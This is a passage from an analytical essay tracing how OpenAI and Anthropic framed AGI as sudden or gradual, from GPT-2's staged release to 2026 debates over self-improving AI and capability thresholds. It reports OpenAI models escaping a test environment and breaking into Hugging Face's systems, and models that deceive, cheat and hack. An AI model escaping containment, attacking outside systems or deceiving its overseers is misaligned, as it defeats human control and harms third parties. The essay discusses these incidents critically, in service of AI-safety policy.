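| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A better detector and an updated report |

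Four research institutions studied the larger versions before their public release. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's news stories. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI wrote that the small final increase made it more inclined to release the full model. It used the weaker version to judge how much danger the stronger one would add, much as it later said one should in a continuous world.

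Other results were less comforting. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute further trained copies of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and the copies produced propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI's best detector was about 95 per cent accurate on the full model's text, but in August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would probably need at least 99.9 per cent. To see why, suppose a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them written by a machine. A detector that correctly classifies 95 per cent of each kind catches 9,500 of the machine's posts but also flags 49,500 written by people. At 99.9 per cent, it catches 9,990 and wrongly flags 990.

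OpenAI also monitored forums where people might plan to misuse the model. Solaiman and colleagues found some discussion of misuse but no sign that anyone was acting on it, and they warned that they could not easily observe states or sophisticated criminals. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November others had released larger models, so withholding the full version no longer achieved much. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule partly to give future developers an example of a complete staged release.

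People disagreed about the policy from the beginning. According to Lawfare, some commentators accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention, and others suggested that it rename itself "ClosedAI". Vanya Cohen, who had helped recreate the model, told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that withholding it slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. The detector results partly support his claim, because the best detectors were trained on the largest model's text. But OpenAI had published samples of that text in May, so researchers could work on detection without the model. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staged release did little good for something so easy to replicate but might set a useful precedent.

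### Was this caution meant for a discontinuous world?

Miles Brundage, who co-wrote both the February announcement and the report on the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, praised most of the 2025 essay but accused OpenAI of rewriting the history of GPT-2. In posts that Nolan quotes, he wrote that the 2019 release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it, because OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step. He said no part of the decision depended on thinking of AGI as discontinuous.

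The evidence from 2019 mostly supports him. All the dangers OpenAI listed involved people misusing GPT-2 or similar models. In an interview given on the day of the announcement, 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, Brundage said that people separated AI's short-term and long-term problems too sharply, partly because they were too confident that AI would not matter until it "suddenly is a huge deal". He saw growing evidence of "a more sort of gradual world". So at least one of the people behind the decision already held the view OpenAI later said it had lacked.

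OpenAI has a better case for saying that it was practising. In August 2019 Jack Clark, then its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that anyone who builds AGI will need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. OpenAI's February announcement had also quoted its Charter's prediction that safety concerns would reduce what it published. But developers who expect gradual progress have just as much reason to practise while the stakes are low. Ilya Sutskever, who imagined waking up to AGI in a 2017 memo, co-wrote the announcement, so some of the people who wrote it may have had a sudden arrival in mind. OpenAI's essay cites nothing from 2019 to show that expecting a sudden arrival influenced the decision.

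Brundage's comparison is not perfect either. OpenAI had trained all four sizes of GPT-2 before announcing it, so lessons from the smaller versions could affect when OpenAI released the full model but not how it built that model. In iterative deployment, such lessons are supposed to affect both. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, a 2023 paper on ways of releasing AI systems, describes GPT-2's gradual release as a way to make time to monitor misuse and study harms. That is close to iterative deployment, so Brundage's word "foreshadowed" fits well.

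OpenAI seems to have edited the disputed passage soon after publishing it. The version Mowshowitz quotes refers to caution "disproportionate to their apparent power" and says OpenAI "didn't release the model". The current version refers to "outsized caution", describes it as a source of safety lessons, and says OpenAI "initially didn't release" GPT-2. Nolan was already quoting the new wording on 7 March. The edit makes the history more accurate, but OpenAI kept the claim that its caution belonged to a discontinuous view of AGI.

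Brundage's main worry was that if OpenAI remembers GPT-2 as a false alarm, people with concerns will need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before anyone listens, and until then the company will "just keep shipping". OpenAI's statement that it should act before risks fully materialise conflicts with waiting for such evidence. But people at the company may learn more from its account of its own past, in which the cautious people were mistaken, than from a general principle.

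### Was the caution excessive?

GPT-2 seems to have done little harm, but nobody knew that in February 2019. Mowshowitz says the worries look silly only in hindsight, and that the point of deploying in steps is to find out whether a model is harmless while the developer can still turn it off. That second point doesn't quite fit GPT-2, because OpenAI released each version as a download and could not take it back. At each stage, OpenAI could still control access only to the larger versions it had not yet released.

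Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, became more critical of the episode. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) looked back on "some very confident claims" that OpenAI had made about safety and policy. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes his argument that well-founded forecasts about AI eventually come true, but that forecasters have a poor record of judging when, on what scale and how severely. Clark saw this as a serious problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify present policies. By then, according to Willison, anyone could train a GPT-2-class model for about $20.

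Clark's criticism applies better to laws, which are hard to undo, than to a nine-month delay. OpenAI was also less confident in its decision than he suggests in his summary, since it had said openly that it might be wrong.

### Altman's version a year later

Altman (2026) discussed GPT-2 again in *Our principles*, published on 26 April, shortly before Musk's lawsuit went to trial. He wrote that OpenAI had been nervous about releasing GPT-2 because it was unsure how the model would affect society. In retrospect, he considered this "a misplaced worry", but he said it led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment, which he called one of the most important things the company had figured out.

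Altman therefore agrees with Brundage that iterative deployment began with GPT-2, whereas OpenAI had used GPT-2 in 2025 to illustrate the approach that iterative deployment replaced. OpenAI withheld the model first and announced a staged release three months later, which supports Altman's account. He still thinks the worry about GPT-2 was a mistake. But elsewhere in the same text he promises "erring on the side of caution in the face of uncertainty" and relaxing constraints as evidence comes in, which is a good description of what OpenAI did with the model.

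AGI is much less prominent in this text than in the Charter. Altman does not define it and mentions it only twice, in OpenAI's mission and in a reference to "other AGI efforts". The Charter is less than half as long, but most of its promises concern how OpenAI will build AGI or what it will do if someone else gets close. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described AGI as "rhetorically defused". The difference in emphasis is only weak evidence that Altman expects something different from AGI, because he was also writing about prosperity, data centres and the concentration of power. He also mentions superintelligence, which the Charter does not.

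Altman expects AI's emergent behaviours to become "increasingly difficult to predict". He sees this as a reason to deploy systems iteratively and learn from how they interact with the world, though he says this cannot be OpenAI's only safety strategy. He also expects periods in which OpenAI will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems before it goes further. If models do become harder to predict, OpenAI will have more to learn from each release, but what it learns will be less reliable for predicting how the next model behaves.

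## What did Sam Altman mean by a gentle singularity, and has he kept to it?

In June 2025, three months after OpenAI published its safety essay, Altman gave a much bolder account of gradual progress on his personal blog. *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Altman thought humanity was close to building superintelligence and that the 2030s would probably be wildly different from any earlier time. He also thought living through this would probably feel "impressive but manageable".

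In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, usually because it goes to infinity. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), which is not Amodei's essay of the same name, explains that in AI the function is the rate of progress. Ordinary exponential growth has no such point, because something that doubles every year is still finite on every date. For it to reach infinity by some date, the doublings have to speed up. If the first takes a year, the second six months, the third three months and so on, infinitely many of them fit into two years. Nobody expects a literal infinity, but "singularity" implies more than fast growth. It implies that progress shortens the wait for more progress.

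The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge applied the idea of a singularity to AI in 1993. According to *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026), Vinge meant the point at which machines surpass human intelligence and begin improving themselves so quickly that people can no longer predict or control what happens. The futurist Ray Kurzweil popularised the term in a 2005 book. He expects AI to do everything a person can by 2029, and people to merge with AI by 2045, multiplying their intelligence a billionfold.

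Kurzweil's singularity may not be a jump either. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes it as an "unmistakable break" and contrasts it with Altman's gradual one. But Brockman told Stratechery that Kurzweil sees technology as exponential if you zoom out and a series of paradigm shifts if you zoom in.

The event horizon in Altman's first sentence is the edge of a black hole. Nothing that crosses it can come back, but a traveller falling into a large enough black hole would notice nothing unusual at the edge. The image therefore suits a gentle singularity fairly well, though it also implies that people can't turn back, which Altman did not discuss.

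### Feedback loops and a timetable

Altman expected feedback loops to speed up progress. In the first, scientists use AI to build better AI. He called this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and acknowledged that it differs from an AI rewriting its own code without help. He wrote that if researchers could do a decade's work in a year or a month, the rate of progress would "obviously be quite different".

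Altman said AI already speeds up research, citing scientists who report being two or three times as productive as before. The economist Robin Hanson asked why, in that case, their wages had not doubled or tripled. Wages often lag behind productivity, so his question doesn't refute the claim, but he had reason to ask it because Altman was relying on scientists' own reports.

In another loop, revenue from AI pays for data centres that run more powerful AI. In the last loop, people make the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, and those robots then dig minerals, drive trucks and run factories to make more robots, chip plants and data centres.

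Altman did not estimate how long the robots would take to copy themselves, though the speed of the whole loop depends on it. If a million robots need a year to build another million, and their copies work at the same rate, there will be about a billion after ten years. If they need three months, there will be about a billion after two and a half years, though the growth is smooth in both cases.

Altman expected automated data centres to push the cost of intelligence down towards the cost of electricity. He wrote that an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar of electricity would power about 29,000 queries.

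Altman wrote that agents able to do real cognitive work had arrived in 2025. Systems that can "figure out novel insights" would likely follow in 2026, and robots that can do tasks in the real world might arrive in 2027. He speculated that by 2035 people might go from solving high-energy physics one year to beginning to colonise space the next.

The essay makes separate claims about smoothness, speed and harmlessness. Altman described a smooth process when he wrote that the singularity "happens bit by bit" along "one smooth curve". The loops and the dates are claims about speed. He also claimed that the change would be harmless, or nearly so, when he wrote that people can adapt to almost anything and will still love their families and swim in lakes in the 2030s. He hoped the world would scale "uneventfully through superintelligence". But he admitted that whole classes of jobs would disappear,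 and that a small misalignment in a product with hundreds of millions of users could do great harm.

"Gentle" describes the first and third of these better than the second. Altman thinks researchers may soon do ten years' work in a month, so he does not expect a takeoff that is slow in calendar time, although Fortune (2025) inferred from his title that he was placing himself in the slow, or at least "slowish", takeoff camp.

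### Does a steep curve only look steep?

Altman's main reason for expecting a gentle transition was that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". He asked readers to imagine hearing in 2020 that something close to AGI would exist by 2025, and then to compare that with what those five years had been like. In 2015 he had thought progress might really "go vertical", but he now treated the vertical part as an illusion that comes from looking ahead.

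Altman is right if the growth is truly exponential. Suppose some measure of AI doubles every year and stands at 1 today. It stood at 1/32 five years ago and will stand at 32 in five years, so it will grow 32 times as much in the next five years as it did in the last five. The same ratio would have held at any earlier point on the curve, so a steep rise ahead is not evidence that a break is coming.

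But if every point on the curve looks the same, no point can mark the start of a takeoff. For the takeoff to have "started", something must have changed by 2025, and the feedback loops are the only candidate Altman offers. These loops also weaken his comparison with 2020. If researchers start doing a decade's work in a year, a measure that used to double annually would grow 1,024-fold in a year. Over a three-year training course, it would grow about a billion-fold instead of 8-fold. The curve may still be smooth, but how people felt between 2020 and 2025, when the loops were weak, is poor evidence of how they will feel once the loops are strong.

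Altman had found it reassuring that the world was "much less weird than it seems like it should be" so close to superintelligence. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz also replied that a technology makes the world weird once it is built, not when it is close, and he called the current period "the calm before the storm".

He also doubted that people had got used to AI. He thought most had found ways to ignore it, and even he had not had time to work out what the newest models could do. If he is right, Altman mistook slow uptake for successful adaptation. A system that competes with people for work will be harder to ignore than a chatbot.

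### What adapting would require

Mowshowitz was harsher about the claim that people can adapt to almost anything. He pointed out that people can't adapt to decapitation, and that no amount of adapting would let them compete with something far more capable at everything. People found new work after the industrial revolution because machines were tools that extended what workers could do, but a superintelligence would do the new jobs better too.

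Mowshowitz saw no reason why the "merge" between people and machines that Altman expected should last any longer than it had in chess. After programs became better than people at chess, a person and a program working together could still beat either alone for a short time, until the person had nothing left to add.

He noted that people also loved their families and swam in lakes in 1000 BCE. By that standard, life has been "not wildly different" throughout recorded history, so Altman was promising little more than that people will still be alive.

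In Altman's plan for avoiding disaster, developers first solve alignment, so that AI systems reliably act on what people collectively want over the long term. They then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, without letting any person, company or country control too much of it. Mowshowitz complained that Altman did not explain how to do the first step and that the two steps conflict. If every system acts on what humanity collectively wants, it is unclear how far an individual user can make one do something else.

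The AI forecaster Eli Lifland objected to Altman's example of misalignment, a social media feed that exploits people's short-term impulses. Lifland thought the example was misleading because he worried most that developers would be unable to align a superintelligence with any goal. Jeffrey Ladish, who also writes about AI risk, replied that Altman had chosen the right target and was just "wildly optimistic" about hitting it.

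I think these objections damage the claim of harmlessness badly and leave the claim of smoothness mostly standing.

Mowshowitz suggested "how exponentials work" as another name for the calm Altman described. The two could expect the same exponential progress and still disagree about whether anyone would survive it, much as Yudkowsky and Christiano did.

### The case for a gentle transition

The best defence of Altman is that the world changes slowly even when AI advances quickly. James Pethokoukis, who writes about economic growth, was sympathetic in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* because important technologies have usually taken a long time to get from the laboratory to the market and raise productivity. In June 2025 he could find no sign of a short timeline in economic data, business adoption or financial markets. He also read the essay as an attempt to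 calm a worried public, though that doesn't make its argument wrong.

OpenAI made the same point in November 2025, writing that AI had passed the popular version of the Turing test, which people had discussed for decades, and "not much about the world changed". Medicine is a good example of why. Insilico Medicine used generative AI to create a drug for a progressive lung disease, and it expects to enrol 320 patients in a trial over 52 weeks. A better model might design a better drug, but the company would still have to wait for the patients. Because such delays differ from field to field, people may be able to deal with the changes a few at a time.

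The defence is weakest for AI research. AI researchers still have to wait for chips and long training runs, but they don't have to recruit patients or persuade hospitals to change their habits. Friction elsewhere in the economy could therefore keep daily life looking normal while the research loop sped up.

Like Altman, Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the AI companies, doubts that future generations will look back on any "single magic moment" as the singularity. He also thinks that if there is one, it won't come this decade, according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*

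### Did AI produce novel insights in 2026?

It did, and the results were much bigger than OpenAI had predicted. The Chinese outlet Xinzhiyuan (2026) lists several from the spring and summer. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In July AI found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem open for 87 years. By September an unreleased OpenAI system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. Altman had not expected that so soon, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026).

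The prediction of "novel insights" was vague and easy to meet. OpenAI was more specific in November 2025, when it expected "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. That forecast was far too cautious. OpenAI's staff could see unreleased models and still misjudged the following ten months. One bad forecast does not prove that progress departed from its trend, but it is hard to reconcile with Altman's claim in the essay that "most of the path in front of us is now lit".

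Brockman gave Stratechery a more ordinary example of the research loop. OpenAI was designing its own chip, Jalapeño, and had about a month left before a deadline. A model had found some improvements to the design. The engineers could verify that the changes were correct but did not yet understand exactly what the model had done. They spent the month getting more improvements instead of studying the ones they had. When they read the changes later, many had been on their own list, though they would never have got round to them.

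These improvements were not very novel, but AI was helping to design the hardware that would run later AI, and people put off understanding its work because they only needed to check it. None of this required a jump in ability. Altman's 2027 prediction about robots is not yet due.

### AGI fades, and keeps coming back

Altman has been less consistent in his use of the term AGI than in his belief in a smooth curve. In a January 2025 post, "Reflections", he claimed that OpenAI knew how to build AGI and was turning to superintelligence, according to Longterm Wiki's *How OpenAI's Sam Altman Is Thinking About AGI and Superintelligence in 2025*. In August he said that AGI was not a very useful term. In September 2026 he accepted the Charter's definition when Fortune put it to him, but warned against getting "pedantic" about whether AI had met it. He said the important thing was that the models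 were extremely capable and had brought both "great potential and real risk".

Three weeks before that interview, though, he had given a date for AGI. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset*, Altman told TIME, which published its interviews with OpenAI's leaders in August as Heath's *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (2026), that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system it would call AGI by the end of the year. He also expected Astra, which OpenAI was about to release, to be the first model that "actually invents new things in a way that matters", which he called "a very AGI-like thing".

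The threshold of the "AGI era" that Brockman announced in September spans three models, which is compatible with gradual progress. He also gave the era a practical meaning, saying that safety, security and alignment were becoming "almost the bottleneck to development".

### "In the singularity"

On 25 July 2026, Altman told Ti Morse (2026), host of the podcast *Relentless*, that "we are now, like, in the singularity" and "this is the moment". A few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

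ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) took Altman to mean that AI had reached the point where it can improve itself, but none of the remarks it quotes goes that far. According to Xinzhiyuan, he said in the same interview that everything was growing exponentially and that no single moment felt like a tipping point. But he added that this was also a decisive period, in which the curve might go one way or another.

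That last remark changes his account more than the word "singularity" does. In 2025 he had described one smooth curve, and now he described a curve that forks. Even if people approach the fork gradually, they could end up in very different places depending on which way they go.

Several experts denied that the singularity had arrived. Riemer and Peter argued that a language model cannot make itself smarter, because its parameters stay fixed after training. The model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. This is a good objection to the idea that a model rewrites itself as it runs, but Altman had already conceded in 2025 that models did not do this. Self-improvement can also happen across a whole company, if one model helps to write the code, design the chips and choose the experiments that produce the next. Riemer and Peter reply that people still start and direct that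 process, but people could direct it less and less without any model changing its own parameters.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge used a stricter definition of the singularity in Al Jazeera's *Sam Altman says AI has entered ‘singularity’*. He defined it as AI transforming civilisation in ways that people cannot predict or control, most likely because it is rapidly designing its own successors. He said "we aren't there yet".

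Quiroz-Gutierrez noticed that if the singularity begins while daily life still seems normal, people can treat every new ability as another sign that it has arrived. Altman's version is therefore very hard to disprove, and a listener can learn little from it about what should happen next.

### The button

By September, Altman sounded less serene than he had fifteen months earlier, when he hoped for an uneventful transition. Early that month he told Axios (2026) that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody". Two weeks later, when a Fortune interviewer mentioned his wild week, he answered, "They're all wild now." He said that the Hugging Face incident had been OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call, and that the company should not train or deploy a model without a credible case that people can control it. OpenAI had already paused training runs to strengthen its safeguards.

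On 6 December Altman appeared on a podcast run by the venture capital firm a16z, where, according to Sanders (2026) in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, he placed humanity "on the eve of the singularity". He had already put humanity past the event horizon in 2025 and inside the singularity in July, so these phrases are best read as ways of saying "very close" and not as measurements.

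His confidence was "not super-high" that a company could "push the button on full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) without anything going wrong for people, so he wanted limits on "how fast and how far" the process may go. He also said that governments would need to limit how intelligent models may become relative to people, so that people can still understand them and make good predictions. He said this was hard for him to accept as a "natural-born tech accelerationist". He did not think the limit had to last forever, because he expects people to get smarter too.

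A cap of this kind would be difficult to write. Riemer and Peter point out that no single scale measures both people and machines, and AI already far exceeds people at some tasks while failing at others. A regulator could more easily limit something countable, such as the computing power a company uses for research that no person supervises. Altman did not propose a measure in the remarks Sanders reports.

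Altman still believes in a decisive threshold, but he now mostly attaches it to AI that improves itself instead of to AGI. This is not entirely new. In 2015 he already gave self-improving software as the reason progress might go vertical, and OpenAI expressed concern in its 2023 essay about an AGI that could speed up its own development. But he and OpenAI now describe the self-improvement threshold much more sharply. The image for it changed from a larva, which grows by degrees, in June 2025 to a button by December 2026. Between the two, in November 2025, OpenAI wrote that the whole field might need to slow down as it got closer to systems capable of self-improvement.

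AI could improve smoothly up to the day when a company decides to press the button, by no longer checking its research and letting it run. Altman can therefore believe in both the curve and the button without contradicting himself, but he can no longer easily claim that the curve will be gentle whatever people do. OpenAI is also working towards the button, since an automated AI researcher is one of its main goals. TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'* takes its title from a June 2026 note by Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, but the two did not give up the goal of building an automated researcher.

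On the podcast, Altman compared his limits with another rule, under which everybody could use a model before its developer used it for automated research. That rule would extend iterative deployment to self-improvement by giving the public time to find a model's faults before it is used to help build its successor. Altman said limits seemed more important to him.

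## Did Anthropic change its view of AGI?

Anthropic did not change its view of AGI in the way OpenAI says its own view changed. Anthropic's first long public statement on the subject, from March 2023, already described progress as predictable and warned of sudden changes. Its leaders still hold both views, but in 2026 they changed their minds about how fast the company and the industry should move.

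Amodei and several of his co-founders had worked at OpenAI before 2021, so some of them may once have expected a recognisable AGI moment too. But according to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), members of its founding team developed scaling laws in 2019, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it. This work helped make progress look predictable, and people who think progress is predictable have less reason to expect AGI to arrive suddenly.

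### Supercomputers and a "marketing term"

In late 2024 Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman why he disliked the term AGI. He compared using it to saying in the 1990s that supercomputers would one day arrive and do marvellous things such as sequencing genomes. Computers got faster and scientists sequenced genomes, but supercomputers did not arrive on any particular day. Amodei saw AI as a similar "smooth exponential". He believed in AGI if the term meant that AI would keep improving until it was smarter than people, and then improve further, but he thought it was meaningless as a name for some separate thing. In January 2025 he told CNBC that he had always considered AGI a "marketing term".

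This is mostly the claim that AGI is a matter of degree, though "smooth exponential" also implies that progress will stay on trend. The supercomputer analogy is little help in understanding self-improvement. Engineers used fast computers to design faster ones, but people still directed the design, which would not be true of an AI that took over the whole job.

### What Anthropic wrote in 2023

*Core views* came out a few weeks after OpenAI called the first AGI a point on a continuum. Anthropic noted that the computing power used for the largest models had been growing tenfold a year. It concluded from simple extrapolation that AI might equal or exceed people at most intellectual tasks within a decade. Anthropic wrote that it might prefer a transition that took centuries, but had to prepare for the one it expected.

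It gave several reasons why this transition might still feel abrupt. AI was starting to help with AI research, which could make the transition "especially swift". Large models also differed in kind from small ones, with "sudden, unpredictable changes" as they grew. Some problems might appear only once a system understood its place in the world and could deceive people. In the worst case, where alignment is essentially impossible, everything might look fine until very powerful AI existed.

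Anthropic therefore expected broad measures of ability to improve smoothly, while particular abilities and behaviours might jump. These expectations are compatible, much as the jumps in single fields that Brockman listed in 2019 could add up to fairly steady progress.

Anthropic also drew a different practical lesson from gradual progress than OpenAI did. It agreed that researchers need to study real systems and learn as they go, and thought some safety research was possible only on the largest models. But it did not conclude that it had to release those models. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research, and began deploying it only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

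### "Powerful AI" as a destination

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei avoided the term "AGI" and wrote about "powerful AI" instead. He defined it as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can, and carry out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks without supervision. Its owner could run millions of copies, each working perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei summed this up as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and thought it might exist as early as 2026.

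Dario Amodei did not expect a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" to transform the world overnight, because experiments take time, data may be missing, and laws and habits slow people down. He estimated that AI might compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. That would be gradual compared with an intelligence explosion over a weekend, but still far faster than anything biologists have experienced.

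A list of properties is easier to check than "AGI", but a system can acquire the properties one at a time. *Dario Amodei, The Adolescence of Technology*, a short commentary on his later essay, reduces the list to a checklist of five. It describes using digital tools as well under way and coordinating many copies as a significant obstacle. By the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had coordinated well enough to attack Hugging Face. People could therefore agree on Amodei's whole list and still disagree about the year powerful AI arrived, as they do about AGI.

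In January 2026, Amodei asked readers of *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) to suppose that a literal country of 50 million geniuses were to "materialize somewhere in the world" in about 2027. He used the image to help people think about the dangers, so it is unfair to read it as a forecast of a sudden jump. Still, a country that appears all at once is an odd image for a technology that arrives gradually.

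In the same essay, Amodei saw a "smooth, unyielding increase" in AI's cognitive abilities behind the public's changing moods. He also described a feedback loop that was growing stronger every month, and thought that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation by itself. Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had described a similar path in *The Checklist* in 2024. He expected the phase before broadly superhuman AI to begin gradually and ambiguously, but wrote that it "may end abruptly" if AI-assisted research set off an intelligence explosion.

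A month later, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *We are near the end of the exponential*, Amodei told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that he thought the country of geniuses was just a few years away. The episode's title comes from a remark he made in the interview. An exponential curve has no end, so he presumably meant that progress was about to reach the level he cared about. He still described progress as a smooth curve, as he had in the supercomputer comparison, but he now gave it an endpoint.

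Amodei's date for powerful AI has moved a little. In 2024, he gave 2026 as the earliest year. In June 2026, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) that powerful AI was likely if scaling laws held for "only a year or two longer". He had always allowed that it could take longer, so this is not a failed prediction, but it shows how easily powerful AI can remain a year or two away in forecasts based on smooth progress.

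### How capability thresholds work

In *Core views*, Anthropic promised to commit to developing models beyond a certain capability threshold only if it could meet safety standards. It published its first Responsible Scaling Policy six months later. The policy was the first framework of its kind, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones.

The first version worked like the safety levels in a biology laboratory, where more dangerous germs require stricter containment. Anthropic would test a model for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective computing power. If the model had reached the next level and the matching safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause. This method relies on fairly smooth progress, because if abilities leapt from harmless to catastrophic between two tests, the second test would reveal the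 danger too late.

It can also be hard to tell when a model has crossed a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its third level of protections to Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model needed them, but it could no longer rule that out. If AI progress is gradual, most thresholds will probably be this hard to identify.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) names four thresholds and sets out what a developer should be able to argue convincingly for each. Anthropic listed version 3.4 of the policy, in force since July 2026, as current on 2 December.

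| Threshold | What the AI could do | What a developer should show |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical and biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use them | Individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need | The same for well-resourced attackers |
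| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | The AI will not do so |
| Automated research in key fields | Fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams | Users, thieves, insiders and the AI itself are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

The right-hand column contains only recommendations for the whole industry. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. Version 3, from February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful set the pace, and that it therefore "cannot commit" to following the recommendations alone. It now sets itself a separate, less demanding list of tasks, such as logging and monitoring all critical AI development inside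 the company.

The employee who led the rewrite admitted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". The company had always reserved the right to revise the policy. GovAI thought it better, on balance, to be honest about constraints than to retain promises that a company would not follow in practice. Both points are fair, but Anthropic now owes the public an explanation at a threshold where people had expected it to stop.

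Anthropic still promises to delay in only one case. If it has built, or is about to build, a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will hold back until it can make a strong safety argument. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. OpenAI's Charter promised to stop competing if another project got close to AGI first, whereas Anthropic promises to slow down if it is well ahead. Neither promise covers a close race, which is the most likely case, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

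### A threshold on the slope of the curve

The threshold for automated AI research best shows how Anthropic draws a line within progress it treats as smooth. A lab crosses the threshold if its models can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also crosses the threshold if it observes or expects progress at double the earlier rate, provided that automation is a plausible reason for much of the increase and that continuing the trend would probably speed up progress further.

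Anthropic uses "double" to mean that one year brings as much progress as two years used to. In its example, better algorithms and more computing power normally multiply a model's effective scale by 9 each year. At double the rate, they would multiply it by 81 in one year, which would normally take two. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to reach the threshold, because it would not necessarily double progress.

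This threshold is a limit on how steep the curve gets, and the curve can pass it without a break or a sudden new ability. AI Impacts would not call the result a discontinuity, because a year at double speed puts AI one year ahead of its old trend, far short of the ten-year jumps that the group found to be rare.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026 when it warned investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. On 10 November it told them that it had met it, as Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The day before the announcement, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

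Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. The second statement extrapolates from a trend, so someone who expected AGI to arrive suddenly could hardly have made it. Declaring a threshold early also leaves time to prepare. But hardly anyone outside the company can check a forecast about unreleased models, and the company kept developing them after declaring the threshold.

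### Why Amodei decided to slow down

In June 2026 Amodei still wanted rules that matched the dangers already visible. He compared AI models to aeroplanes, which need independent testing before they can carry passengers. He thought the most powerful systems might one day be more like nuclear material and need stricter rules, but did not want to "get ahead of ourselves".

By September, Amodei had gone further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. He also cited the attack on Hugging Face, worrying that a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He wanted companies to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, democratic countries to coordinate on limits, and governments to seek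 agreement with authoritarian states as well.

He said he had not wanted this in 2023, when thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause, because models were then too weak to act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively. Researchers would have had little use for the extra time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, and he called them "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He thought an extra year or two would be much more useful now.

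This follows from *Core views*, which had argued that the most serious problems might appear only in models close to human level. It also counts against the belief that developers can learn about stronger systems from weaker ones. If they learned so little from the models of 2023 about those of 2026, they may learn little from today's models about those of 2029. Amodei could reply that the most important behaviours have now appeared, so later models will bring more of the same. That may be right, but it assumes that later models will rarely differ in kind from today's.

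### The measures of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He did not want authoritarian states to build AI first, he expected great benefits, and he thought developers could build AI safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. But he thought this was the "most treacherous stretch of the journey" and that companies had to slow down to get through it.

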